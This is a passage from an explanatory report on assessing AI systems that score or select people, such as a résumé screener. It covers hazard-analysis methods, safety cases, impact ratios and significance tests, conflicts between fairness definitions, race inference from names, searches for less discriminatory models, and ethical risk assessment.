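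A careful FMEA can also include a row for a recruiter who trusts the score too much, but the team has to think of that row unprompted. In STPA, drawing the control structure requires the team to ask what the recruiter knows and who corrects the recruiter's mistakes. However, STPA does not rank the unsafe actions it identifies, so a team with fifty of them and a month to fix them still needs another way to judge likelihood and severity.

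The driverless-car company Waymo reports in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) that it uses both FMEA and STPA, and that STPA may be better at finding dangerous interactions between components. Direct comparisons of the two methods are rare. In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), people who analysed safety-critical software with STPA were on average 12% more effective than those who used FMEA, but they took 22 minutes longer. The gain is modest, and software whose behaviour engineers specify in advance is easier to analyse than a model that learned its behaviour from data.

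### Trials on AI systems and hiring

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon tried STPA on three AI systems: the sepsis model, software that adjusts insulin doses for people with diabetes, and image generators that artists use to sketch out videos. The method worked on all three, but the team had to broaden the idea of loss to include things like privacy and creativity, and to allow for models that change after release. Several of the most useful findings were about organisations. For example, model developers often had no contact with the people who had collected their data, so nobody told the collectors what was missing.

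The analysis also took a lot of work. For the insulin system, the lead researcher met two specialists every month for eight months. The results depend on the analyst, since someone who leaves the recruiter out of the diagram will find no hazards involving recruiters. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon suggest that several people with different backgrounds do the analysis separately and compare the hazards they find.

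The trial closest to the résumé screener used a related method. In *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes*, Broccia, Lelii and colleagues (2026) adapted an older safety technique, preliminary hazard analysis, to look for unfairness in how organisations hire. They first tested it on an invented process in which an AI system ranks applicants and a recruiter can overrule it. Three analysts found eight hazards, including recruiters who rely too heavily on the ranking and software that misrepresents people with unusual careers.

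The researchers then studied two real employers, a manufacturer with about 2,000 staff and a new university school with about 150. They interviewed human-resources staff, drew a diagram of each hiring process and asked the staff to correct it. Two analysts then searched the diagrams separately. Both had independently found only 7 of the 15 hazards eventually listed for the manufacturer and 6 of the 14 for the school. A single analyst might have missed any of the others, which made up more than half of each list.

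Only four of the 29 hazards involved AI. At the school, for example, applicants who prepared with the same language model used to write the interview questions might have an unfair advantage. Most of the others were older problems, such as job descriptions written with a favourite in mind, reviewers who prefer backgrounds like their own, and tired committees. An employer that tests only its résumé model will miss all of these older problems, some of which produce the records used to train the next model.

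The staff accepted most of the findings but corrected some. The manufacturer's human-resources director agreed that the layout of a CV could sway reviewers, but rejected the proposed standard form as too impersonal for the company. Staff at the school said the analysts were wrong to think nobody oversaw hiring, and pointed to informal arrangements missing from the diagram. The trial involved only three staff members across the two organisations, too few to show much about how widely employers would welcome the method. But their corrections show that analysts need to check their lists with people who know the work.

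Broccia and colleagues also replaced FMEA's multiplication with a table that combines impact and likelihood, but the table still mixes ranks. A critical harm that rarely happens gets the same medium risk rating as a minor harm built into the process. They have not yet tested how reliable the ratings are.

### What practitioners say about the methods

Two interview studies from 2022 give different impressions of whether companies would use these methods. Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies between June and August 2022. All of them worked on the social and ethical risks of AI, mostly as researchers, advisers or managers, and only two were engineers.

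The interviewees' existing practice was improvised. They usually began by listing possible harms, alone or with colleagues from other fields, and then ran statistical tests designed afresh for each project. Some also questioned product teams about their methods and intentions. Four of the six companies had a formal ethics review, but interviewees did not agree on which risks a review should cover. Some meant harm to users or society, others breaches of the company's AI principles, and a few violations of human rights. One programme manager said teams had to decide for themselves what was fair enough and worried about being liable if they were wrong.

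The interviewees liked that both methods would add structure to their work. Many already did something like FMEA when they tried to foresee problems, and they valued its sequence from failure to effect to cause. They liked STPA for starting with the people affected and for showing how a model fits into a larger decision.

They also saw obstacles. The functions of a large model are hard to list because no identifiable part of it does any one job. Several people said that FMEA largely leaves out the setting in which people use a system. Others worried that STPA's arrows of control and feedback are too crude to represent real social relationships. STPA would also require more training and more cooperation between teams. Above all, they described the same pressure to launch that ethicists in product teams face. One product manager said the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture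 is at".

The interviewees gave first impressions of the two methods. None was an expert in safety engineering. The interviewer explained each method in about five minutes, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and then discussed it with them for ten. Their answers are good evidence of what AI companies lacked in 2022, but weak evidence that either method would provide it.

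For *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022) interviewed eight people close to engineering about the hazard analysis they had seen in practice. Only one described a formal process that a company tracked, and even that process was hard to keep current as the product changed. Teams recorded hazards in spreadsheets, which soon went out of date. One company liked the thinking behind a new method but found it too complicated for its schedule. A consultant described a client that had trouble training staff in System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA).

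Interviewees said some companies had been discouraged from examining hazards because a record of a known danger could make them culpable. The subject was so sensitive that the researchers had to approach 37 people to get eight interviews, and two of the interviewees asked to see the questions in advance. Teams also often lacked relevant expertise. One left its designer out of discussions about hazards "because he doesn't have AI in his title", although a designer is likely to know how users will misread a screen.

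Eight people are too few to represent an industry, and both studies are now four years old. Still, Martelaro and colleagues have the more useful evidence on adoption, because some of their interviewees had seen organisations struggle to put such methods into practice. Although the two studies differ in tone, interviewees in both thought the work was worth doing and blamed time and incentives for it not being done.

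*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) advises AI companies to limit the work at first by choosing a single danger and assigning one or two people to it. Someone who already works in system safety could learn STPA in a few weeks, and later analyses could reuse parts of the first. The advice is sensible for the résumé vendor too, though a small pilot will not help if managers ignore its findings.

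### Why the operating context matters

Every step of the analyses above relied on knowing where the employer would use the model. Khlaaf argues that any risk assessment depends on such knowledge. The severity and likelihood of a harm depend on who uses the system, on whom, and for what. Engineers of self-driving cars therefore define an operational design domain, the conditions in which a car should work properly. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe on a city street in snow.

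Khlaaf proposes the same for other AI systems. The team would record the application, the people involved, the part of the system where a problem could enter, the protected characteristics at stake and the assets to protect, such as data. It would then look for hazards in combinations of these. In one of Khlaaf's examples, a skin-cancer classifier is trained on too few pictures of darker skin, so it is more likely to mistake a cancer for something harmless when the patient has darker skin.

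For the résumé screener, the operating context might be English-language résumés for warehouse jobs in one country, with a recruiter reading those near the cut-off. The assessment would no longer hold if the employer used the same model to hire nurses, because career breaks, foreign qualifications and job titles mean different things in nursing, and a wrong decision has different consequences.

This is a problem for general-purpose models, which people use for everything from recipes to legal advice. Khlaaf calls assessing such a model intractable unless someone defines its operating context, because it has too many uses, each with its own risks. She wants a separate assessment for each intended use, much as aviation regulators approve a particular design against particular requirements.

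Developers of general-purpose models already assess dangers such as help with cyberattacks without knowing who their users will be. They do this by specifying the danger and the kind of attacker and target, which supplies much of the missing context. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon similarly narrowed their analysis of image generators from "use of the tool", which was too vague to analyse, to an artist making and publishing one storyboard.

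Khlaaf's argument is therefore best read as a limit on what a developer can claim. Tests of a language model can reveal faults, including some that will matter almost everywhere, but they cannot show that the model is safe for choosing warehouse staff. If the vendor builds its résumé screener on someone else's language model, the vendor and the employer still have to assess the screener themselves.

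### Safety cases

After a hazard analysis, a team has diagrams, tables, test results and a list of commitments, and someone must still decide whether these justify using the system. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Khlaaf lists safety cases and STPA among the techniques engineers need for complex systems whose parts affect one another.

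A safety case starts with a claim precise enough to be wrong. The vendor and the employer might claim that version 3 of the résumé screener is safe enough to shortlist applicants for warehouse jobs at this company, provided that recruiters read every résumé within ten points of the cut-off. They then break this down into smaller claims and attach evidence to each:

- The team has found the important hazards. The evidence is the STPA, together with the comments of recruiters and of an outside reviewer who tried to add to it.
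- The safeguards work. The evidence includes records of which résumés recruiters opened, and the mistakes that a second recruiter found among the rejections.
- The remaining differences between groups are acceptable. The evidence includes the impact ratio for each group, and a signed explanation of who judged the result acceptable and by what standard.
- The employer will notice if things get worse. The evidence is a monitoring plan that names the person who can switch the model off.

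The argument is the explanation of why the evidence supports each claim, and reviewers should examine it most closely. Test results from last year's applicants support a claim about this year's only if the two groups are similar, so the case has to include that assumption and a reason to believe it. Records showing that recruiters opened every borderline résumé do not support the claim that recruiters correct the model's mistakes if the average résumé stayed open for only four seconds.

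Unlike a completed checklist, a safety case exposes this kind of gap. But the people who write it usually want the system to go ahead, and a team that sets out to show that a product is safe tends to collect evidence that it is. The vendor can counter this by asking someone with no stake in the sale to write the strongest case against release, and by answering it in the same document.

Like an audit, a safety case covers only the version it names. It also holds only under the conditions stated in its claim. If the employer stops asking recruiters to read the borderline résumés, it needs a new safety case before it screens anyone else.

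## How bias is measured in systems that score or select people

Analysts may suspect from a hazard analysis that the résumé screener will penalise career breaks, but they cannot tell from it how many women would miss out on an interview as a result. To estimate that number, they need the screener's results, either from real applicants or from a trial run on old résumés.

### The impact ratio and the four-fifths guideline

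In the example hiring round, 1,000 men and 600 women apply. The model selects 300 of the men and 120 of the women, so the selection rates are 30% and 20%. Women's impact ratio is 0.20 / 0.30 = 0.67.

American analysts usually compare this figure with 0.8, the threshold in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) reprints the passage under which federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, an unequal effect that the employer may have to justify. The model would have had to select 144 women, 24 more than it did, to reach this threshold.

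The guideline is a rule of thumb, not a definition of discrimination. Under its wording, a smaller difference can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant.

Its official standing is also weakening. The law firm NT Lakis reports in *OPM removes uniform guidelines references from federal hiring regulations* that the federal personnel office dropped the guidelines from its own rules on 31 July 2026, after a Justice Department opinion against them. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law on job discrimination, has sent the White House a proposal to rescind them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reports that the commission's agenda projects a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. The ratio will remain a useful measurement even if the guidelines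 are rescinded.

The ratio has two weaknesses. It does not show the size of the gap between groups. Selection rates of 3% and 2% give a ratio of 0.67, as do rates of 90% and 60%, but the gap is one interview per hundred applicants in the first case and thirty in the second. The ratio also depends on which outcome the analyst counts. The screener rejects 70% of men and 80% of women, and dividing those rates gives 0.875, which looks like a pass. A report should therefore give the rates and the number of applicants as well as the ratio.

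### Could the gap be chance?

Even a fair model will select slightly more men in some rounds and slightly more women in others. The usual check is a two-proportion z-test. The analyst first calculates the selection rate for everyone together:

p̂ = (300 + 120) / (1,000 + 600) = 0.2625

The test then divides the gap between the groups by the amount that chance would typically produce:

z = (0.30 − 0.20) / √[0.2625 × 0.7375 × (1/1,000 + 1/600)] ≈ 4.4

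Analysts usually call a result statistically significant if z is at least 1.96, which happens by chance about one time in twenty. A z of 4.4 would happen by chance only about once in 90,000 rounds.

If a smaller employer has a tenth of the applicants and the model selects 30 of 100 men and 12 of 60 women, the rates and the impact ratio are the same as before, but z is about 1.4. Chance would produce a gap this large in roughly one round in six.

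The smaller employer has not shown that its model is fair. Its results are compatible with a true gap anywhere from about 3.5 percentage points in women's favour to 23.5 points in men's. If the true rates are 30% and 20%, a test on 160 applicants will miss the difference about seven times in ten. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the federal guidelines allow evidence from a longer period or from similar use elsewhere. The employer could combine a year of hiring data for the same job, or ask the vendor for results from other customers.

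Very large numbers cause the opposite problem. If the model selected 30% of 100,000 men and 29% of 60,000 women, z would be 4.2, almost as high as in the original round, but the impact ratio would be 0.97. *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly* (2023), a study of hiring models, relied on the ratio because even minor differences become significant with thousands of applicants.

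Analysts therefore need the ratio to judge how large a gap is and the test to judge whether it is more than chance. Neither can show whether the gap arose because the screener penalises career breaks, because more of the men had done the job before, or for some other reason. A model can also pass both checks and still be unfair, for example by choosing men on merit and women at random but at the same rate.

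### Pooled results can hide unequal jobs

Measured bias depends heavily on which applicants the analyst groups together. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) examined about 4.2 million applications that the vendor pymetrics had screened for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games, and a model built for each position either recommended them or did not.

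Across all applications, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. The vendor's researchers had also found no worrying differences in pooled results. But US guidelines apply to each job separately, so Bommasani and colleagues repeated the analysis for each position. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 136 (17.6%) had both an impact ratio below 0.8 and a statistically significant z-score.

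Hundreds of tests will produce some statistically significant results by chance. After a standard correction for this, the share fell to 10.6%. About a quarter of all applications from Black applicants went to positions with adverse impact, even though the vendor tried to remove bias from every model before release.

The same could happen with the résumé screener. If it favours women for office jobs and men for warehouse jobs, the vendor's pooled ratio could be close to 1 even though the ratio for women in the warehouse round is 0.67.

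### Three definitions of fairness

Unlike selection rates, two other common definitions take into account whether applicants could do the job. In the formulas below, d = 1 means the model selects an applicant, Y = 1 means the applicant would do the job well, and S is the model's score.

- Equal selection rates: P(d = 1 | women) = P(d = 1 | men).
- Equal error rates: the false positive rate, FPR = P(d = 1 | Y = 0), and the false negative rate, FNR = P(d = 0 | Y = 1), are each the same for women and men. In hiring, a false positive is an unsuitable applicant who gets an interview, and a false negative is a suitable one who does not.
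- Calibration: P(Y = 1 | S = s, women) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, men) for every score s. This is the test that the health-care algorithm failed when the outcome was illness: people with the same score should turn out alike, whatever their group.

Some analysts check only one kind of error. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) uses the equal opportunity difference, which subtracts the share of suitable applicants selected in the advantaged group from the share in the disadvantaged group. A difference of zero means that suitable applicants in both groups have the same chance of being selected.

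If the model outputs only yes or no, calibration requires the positive predictive value, PPV = P(Y = 1 | d = 1), to be the same for both groups. The PPV is the share of selected applicants who turn out to be suitable.

### Why the definitions conflict

A model usually cannot meet all three definitions if the groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of suitable applicants. The proof takes only a few lines. Take a group of N applicants with base rate p. The model selects N × p × (1 − FNR) suitable people and N × (1 − p) × FPR unsuitable ones. The PPV is the suitable share of everyone it selects:

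PPV = p(1 − FNR) / [p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR]

Rearranging gives the equation that *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) made well known:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR, only the base rate, p, differs on the right side of the equation, so their false positive rates must differ too. The table shows this for two groups of 1,000 applicants, each with a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2.

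| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Suitable applicants | 500 | 300 |
| Suitable and selected | 400 | 240 |
| Unsuitable and selected | 100 | 60 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 100 / 500 = 0.20 | 60 / 700 ≈ 0.086 |

The people this model selects are equally likely to be suitable in both groups, and it misses the same share of suitable people in each. Yet unsuitable applicants in group A are more than twice as likely to get an interview as those in group B, and group B's impact ratio is 0.6. The developer could set both error rates to 0.2 in both groups, but then only 63% of the people selected from group B would be suitable, compared with 80% from group A. Selections can be equally reliable and both error rates equal across groups only if the base rates are equal or the model makes no mistakes.

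*Fair prediction with disparate impact* applied the equation to COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants, so wherever the score had equal predictive value for both groups, its error rates had to differ. Choosing which error rate should be equal is an ethical question, because the errors do different kinds of harm. In COMPAS, a false positive labels a person who would not have reoffended as dangerous. In hiring, a false positive wastes an hour of the employer's time, while a false negative denies the applicant a chance of a job.

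Companies choose different measures. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about how US lenders test for discrimination. Several described impact ratios and similar measures of unequal outcomes. One lender compared the model's predicted default rates for each group with that group's past defaults, and considered the model low-risk if it did not widen the gap. This test is close to a calibration standard. The model in the table could pass at this lender and fail at one that uses impact ratios.

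### Unreliable outcomes

Error rates and calibration are only as reliable as the record of who was suitable. The health-care algorithm discussed earlier was biased because its developer chose the wrong outcome to predict, and hiring records are at least as doubtful a measure.

Suppose an employer uses the screener to hire 100 men and 100 women, and 80 in each group do the job well. Managers give good ratings to all 80 of those men but only 64 of those women. Based on these ratings, the PPV is 0.80 for men and 0.64 for women. An analyst who trusted the ratings would conclude that the model scored women too high, and might recommend a higher cut-off for them.

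An occupational psychologist might suggest comparing the ratings with something managers do not judge, such as picking errors or completed orders. This comparison could reverse the finding.

Many models do not learn from ratings. Pymetrics, for example, trained each model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in a role from random people in its database. Such a model measures how closely a candidate resembles current staff, whether or not those staff are good at the job. Bommasani and colleagues note that employers influenced the model mainly by choosing those employees.

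The employer in the example has no outcomes for the 1,180 rejected applicants, a gap that the STPA revealed, so the false negative rate is unknown. The employer could interview a random sample of them, which takes time but gives direct evidence. Reading a sample of rejected résumés is quicker but provides an opinion rather than an outcome. Selection rates can be calculated without outcomes, which is probably one reason they remain the standard measure.

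### Small and intersecting groups

Testing one trait at a time can miss bias against people with a particular combination of traits. Suppose an employer has 100 applicants in each of four groups, and the model selects 25 White men, 30 White women, 30 Black men and 19 Black women. Women's selection rate is 89% of men's, and Black applicants' rate is 89% of White applicants', so both comparisons pass. But Black women's impact ratio is 0.19 / 0.30 = 0.63. With only 100 people in each group, this gap is just short of statistical significance (z = 1.8).

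Some groups are so small that no result could be significant. The screener rejects about 74% of all applicants, so it would reject every member of a group of nine by chance about 6% of the time. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates this limit for groups of different sizes.

Error rates need even more data, because each one is calculated only from people with a particular true outcome. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of clinical risk models, simulated audits in which suitable patients in one group were five percentage points less likely to be correctly identified. The audits detected this gap 9% of the time with 500 patients in each group and 73% of the time with 8,000. None of the 78 subgroups in the study's real data had as many as 8,000 patients. The median subgroup had 308, and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30.

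For such groups, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends reporting the raw gap, the confidence interval, the number of people and the smallest gap the test could have detected. If the test is inconclusive, the report should list the group as unresolved rather than passed. The paper also recommends examining other kinds of evidence, such as which features the system uses and how the organisation makes decisions. For example, if the model rejects all nine blind applicants, a specialist will learn more by checking whether the software could read their résumés than a statistician can from nine results.

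### Inferring race from names and addresses

All these tests require analysts to know each person's group, but analysts often lack that information. In the pymetrics data, race was missing for 60% of applicants and gender for 52%. If the people who left the question blank fared differently from those who answered, the measured gap will be wrong by an unknown amount.

US lenders face a legal obstacle as well, since they generally may not ask for an applicant's race except for mortgages. Many estimate it instead with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a surname with an address. For race r, surname s and area g, the formula is:

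P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)

The denominator sums over all racial groups. In a simplified example with two groups, 40% of people with the applicant's surname are Black and 60% are White. The applicant lives in an area that is home to 0.10% of all Black Americans and 0.02% of all White Americans. The probability that the applicant is Black is (0.4 × 0.0010) / (0.4 × 0.0010 + 0.6 × 0.0002), or about 0.77. A variant called BIFSG also uses the first name.

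The method assumes that, within a racial group, surname is unrelated to where people live. That assumption fails when relatives share a surname and a neighbourhood. The method also requires tables of surnames by race, which few places outside the United States have. *ℓBISG* (2026) instead uses lists of names typical of each group.

*STRATA* (2025) reports a 15.1% error rate for BISG among Florida voters. The errors are systematic, and the method often labels minority residents of affluent areas as White.

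In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) tested BIFSG on about 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had stated their race. Of the voters the method labelled Black, 73.9% were Black, and the paper reports this figure as the accuracy for Black voters. But the method correctly identified only 65% of the 433,825 Black voters and labelled 140,072 of them as White.

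Mislabelling which group people belong to usually makes a gap between groups look smaller. Suppose an employer's model selects 30% of White applicants and 20% of Black applicants, but a quarter of those labelled Black are White and a tenth of those labelled White are Black. If the labelling errors are unrelated to who gets selected, the measured rates become 29% and 22.5%, and the impact ratio rises from 0.67 to 0.78. Slightly more labelling error would raise the ratio above 0.8.

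Errors in inferred race can also exaggerate a gap. Xin and colleagues matched the voters to average car-insurance premiums for their postcode, age and sex. By stated race, Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than White voters'. Mixing the groups alone would have reduced the gap to $1.71, but the gap by inferred race was $3.42. The method tends to label people as Black if they live in mostly Black areas, and premiums there were higher.

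Because the premiums were postcode averages, this data probably shows the problem at its worst. Still, a résumé screener that gives weight to an applicant's address, or anything closely related to it, could produce the same distortion.

Some analysts keep the probabilities instead of turning them into labels, as *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) does. In the simplest version, the applicant above counts as 0.77 of a Black applicant and 0.23 of a White one. This avoids treating a 51% guess as a certainty, but it does not remove errors related to the outcome. An employer that invites applicants to state their race can at least compare the estimates with the answers it receives.

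### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

When a test finds a gap, the next step is to look for a model that performs about as well with a smaller gap, which analysts call a less discriminatory alternative. According to Black and colleagues, most lenders search by removing one input at a time and retraining the model. This method is simple, but it cannot find an improvement that depends on several changes made together. A few lenders build thousands of candidate models with different designs and pick the fairest of those that perform within 1% or 2% of the best.

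Training the same design again can also produce a model with a smaller gap between groups, because training involves chance. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, trained about four million small models on public data about income, employment and mortgages, at an estimated cost of $165. Models of the same type often differed by about 20% in the gap between groups but by less than 5% in accuracy. After about 60 models, training another one brought almost no improvement. Hays and colleagues also devised a stopping rule that calculates an upper limit on the likely gain from one more model, which a developer can use to show why it stopped.

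The gains may be smaller in industry, where larger datasets reduce the role of chance. When a developer chooses the best of many candidate models, that model's low score may be partly due to luck in the test data. The developer should measure it again on applicants whose data played no part in the choice.

*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that a less discriminatory alternative exists for nearly every algorithm with a disparate impact. Whether that is right depends on how much accuracy an organisation must be willing to lose. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a strict definition, under which the alternative must be at least as accurate for both groups and at least as fair, and better in one of these respects. Firms use looser tests, and *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) lists three recurring ones: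 the alternative's performance is within one or two percentage points of the current model's, within the margin of error of the current model's, or better than that of an earlier version the firm was content to use.

### The search at Upstart

The most detailed published search concerns Upstart, an American company whose model assesses applicants for personal loans. Two advocacy groups worried that the model's use of education data would disadvantage Black borrowers, and in 2020 they and Upstart appointed the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. The firm's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022) explains the search step by step.

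The monitor estimated applicants' race, calculated impact ratios and set a threshold of 0.90, which is stricter than the federal one. Only the ratio for Black applicants fell below it. The monitor then used software to search for combinations of model inputs and settings that reduced the gap. It discarded most of the results because they were too inaccurate or no fairer, and looked closely at two.

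| Compared with the existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Impact ratio for Black applicants | Higher | At least 0.90 |
| Applicants accepting a loan | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Lenders' and investors' expected profit | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |

The public version omits the exact impact ratios and the definition of the error measure, so outsiders cannot judge how much fairness improved for each added point of error. The profit figures are based on the false assumption that the existing model predicts every loan correctly. They also leave out rejected applicants who would have repaid.

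The existing model's average error was uncertain by about 10 points in either direction. The monitor reasoned that Upstart had accepted that uncertainty when it adopted the model, so an alternative within 10 points should also be good enough. Model 2 met this standard and Model 4 did not. But Upstart updated its model before the monitor finished, so the monitor never formally recommended Model 2.

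Upstart rejected the 10-point standard and wanted to compare the two models directly on the same data, which can reveal a small but consistent loss of accuracy. This is a statistically better way to find out whether one model is more accurate, but it does not establish whether the difference matters, which was the monitor's concern. In one experiment, an alternative model that was 8.9 points worse on data from the development period was only 0.4 points worse on later loans. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because the monitor had used some of the later data to design the alternative.

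The two sides never agreed, though Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the final report, notes that Upstart adopted nearly all the other recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold for starting a search. It warns that firms may rarely or never adopt an alternative model if it must match the existing one exactly. The existing model has an advantage on whatever measure its developers trained it to maximise.

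Lenders have similar arguments internally. One specialist told Black and colleagues that some lenders let a model's performance decline by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it, but refuse a comparable loss to reduce a disparity. The declines they already accept are good evidence that a small loss is tolerable. Many lenders withhold demographic data from the people who build their models because they fear appearing to use race in lending decisions. At one firm, the builders could not see the test results and learned only that they had to change something.

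### Where subject knowledge changes the result

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas argue in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) that numbers alone cannot define an acceptable alternative and that someone has to judge what is reasonable. Earlier steps in the process also require judgment, starting with the choice of whom to count.

Suppose the résumé screener is filling warehouse jobs that require a forklift licence, which 800 of the male applicants and 350 of the female applicants have. The model selects only people with a licence. Counting only licence-holders removes most of the apparent disparity. The selection rates are then 37.5% for men and 34.3% for women, the impact ratio rises from 0.67 to 0.91, and z falls to about 1.0.

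A statistician cannot tell from the data which ratio to use. A recruiter might know that the employer teaches new staff to drive forklifts in their first week. The forklift licence would then not be a real requirement, and it might be causing the gap. The Upstart monitor measured disparities without adjusting for seemingly legitimate criteria, because a fairer criterion might exist.

Specialists also decide which inputs the model may use. At some lenders, reviewers sort inputs into green, yellow and red lists. Green inputs have a clear connection to repaying a loan, yellow ones need more analysis and red ones are forbidden. In warehouse hiring, a statistical test can show that career breaks are more common among women, but someone who knows the work has to judge whether a two-year break affects job performance.

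Someone has to decide what counts as accuracy when comparing candidate models. If the vendor measures it against the ratings of managers who undervalue women, a model that scores capable women correctly will disagree with those ratings and appear less accurate. A team that rejects any model more than 1% less accurate than the current one could then discard the best model it has found.

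## How ethicists choose between fairness standards and weigh harms

Statistical tests can show that a résumé screener treats groups differently, but not which differences are wrong or which to fix first. Well-known accusations of bias sometimes don't explain why a difference is wrong. One critique of COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending, relied on the tool's unequal error rates. *Is calibration a fairness requirement* (Loi and Heitz, 2022) found no clear argument in that critique for why unequal error rates are discriminatory.

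Ethicists identify the people a system affects and the interests and rights those people have at stake. They give reasons for applying one fairness standard rather than another, and they ask whether the organisation should use the system at all. Since they rarely have the authority to stop a release, their influence depends largely on how good their reasons are.

### An ethical risk assessment, step by step

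*Algorithmic Bias and Risk Assessments*, by Hasan, Brown and colleagues, describes how they assessed clients' systems over four years. They work for BABL AI, a consultancy that sells such assessments. Confidentiality agreements prevented them from discussing real clients, so they invented their examples, and outsiders cannot check how well the process worked. For the résumé screener, the process would go roughly as follows.

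1. Agree on the target. The assessors and the vendor decide which model and data to examine and which results the vendor will publish.

2. List the possible harms. The assessors read research and news reports about similar products, then talk to developers, support staff, recruiters and applicants. At this stage they keep even unlikely harms on the list, so that they don't overlook a serious one.

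3. Find the cause of each harm. If the model underrates people with career breaks because it works out their experience from dates, the assessors ask whether it needs to. The vendor could simply ask applicants how long they have done similar work.

4. Rank the harms. The assessors multiply the size of each harm by its likelihood. They do the same for the best alternative without AI, such as recruiters reading every résumé.

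5. Choose and run the bias tests. The ranking guides the choice of groups, measures and data. Once the vendor agrees to the tests, neither side may change them. The assessors also settle the test data in advance, because adding or dropping a few résumés could reverse a small result.

6. Revise the ranking and advise the vendor. The tests may show that a harm is rarer than the assessors expected, or that it falls mostly on one group.

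The comparison in step 4 can show that a model makes fewer mistakes overall than people do but more mistakes that harm one group. Suppose 250 of the 1,000 men and 150 of the 600 women who apply could do the job well. Recruiters reading every résumé would wrongly reject 50 of those men and 45 of those women, while the model would wrongly reject 25 men and 60 women. The model makes 85 of these mistakes instead of 95, but it wrongly rejects 15 more women. Hasan and colleagues discuss a similar possibility with driverless cars, which might hit fewer pedestrians than human drivers do but be more likely to hit people of colour. They argue that the unequal harm should still count as significant.

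Multiplying a harm's size by its likelihood cannot settle such a case, because the product leaves out who bears the harm. It also requires putting a number on losses such as privacy, which makes the result as doubtful as the scores in an FMEA. Ranking harms this way is reasonable for deciding what to examine first, but not for deciding what is acceptable.

### From affected groups to tests

This table shows the results of the first four steps for the résumé screener, with a rough rating of each concern.

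| Affected group | Wrongful rejection | Loss of privacy | No reason or appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with career breaks | High: past managers rarely hired people like them | Medium: a gap can suggest childbirth or illness | High: they cannot correct a wrong guess about the gap |
| Blind applicants | High: the software may read their résumés as blank | Medium: the file format can suggest a disability | High: they may never learn that the file was unreadable |
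| Applicants over 50 | Medium: graduation dates give away their age | Low: their age is often obvious anyway | Medium: they may suspect age bias but cannot check |
| Recruiters | Does not apply | Medium: the vendor may log how often they overrule a score | Medium: they answer for rejections they cannot explain |

Each high rating leads to a different check, and a team that only calculated impact ratios by sex and race would have done none of them. To find out how many suitable women with career breaks it rejects, the employer interviews a random sample of them. For blind applicants, someone runs a few résumés in the relevant formats through the software and checks the output, which takes an afternoon and requires no statistics. For the third column, an assessor tests the employer rather than the model by asking why an application failed and recording how long it takes to reach a person who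 can change the decision.

The law specifies some of the traits that a bias test should cover, and an ethicist can argue for others. *Relative notions of fairness* gives the example of left-handedness. If a single employer rejects left-handed people, it is behaving arbitrarily, but if employers everywhere did so, handedness would start to determine people's place in society and would deserve special concern. By this reasoning, a vendor whose model screens applicants for much of an industry should test for more traits than a single employer would.

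The choice of fairness measure also depends on the job. Hasan and colleagues worry most about false negatives that are more common in some groups than in others, because these exclude qualified people. For jobs such as engineering or medicine, they also worry about false positives, because an unqualified person could do serious damage.

### The case for equal selection rates

One argument for equal selection rates is that an interview is a benefit, and each group of applicants should get its share. A more practical argument in hiring is that this standard, unlike the others, does not rely on managers' doubtful records of who was suitable.

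The main objection to this standard is that a model could break it without making a mistake. If 30% of the men and 20% of the women could do the job, a perfect model would select those shares, the same rates that gave the résumé screener its impact ratio of 0.67. The objection is sound, but an employer can rely on it only with good evidence that the groups differ in suitability, and biased past ratings are not good evidence.

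*Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (2025) points out that equal selection rates keep the screening stage from adding bias but do not correct disparities that already exist. Women are 37.5% of the applicants in the example, so they would be 37.5% of those selected, even if a badly worded advertisement had discouraged hundreds more women from applying.

### The case for equal error rates

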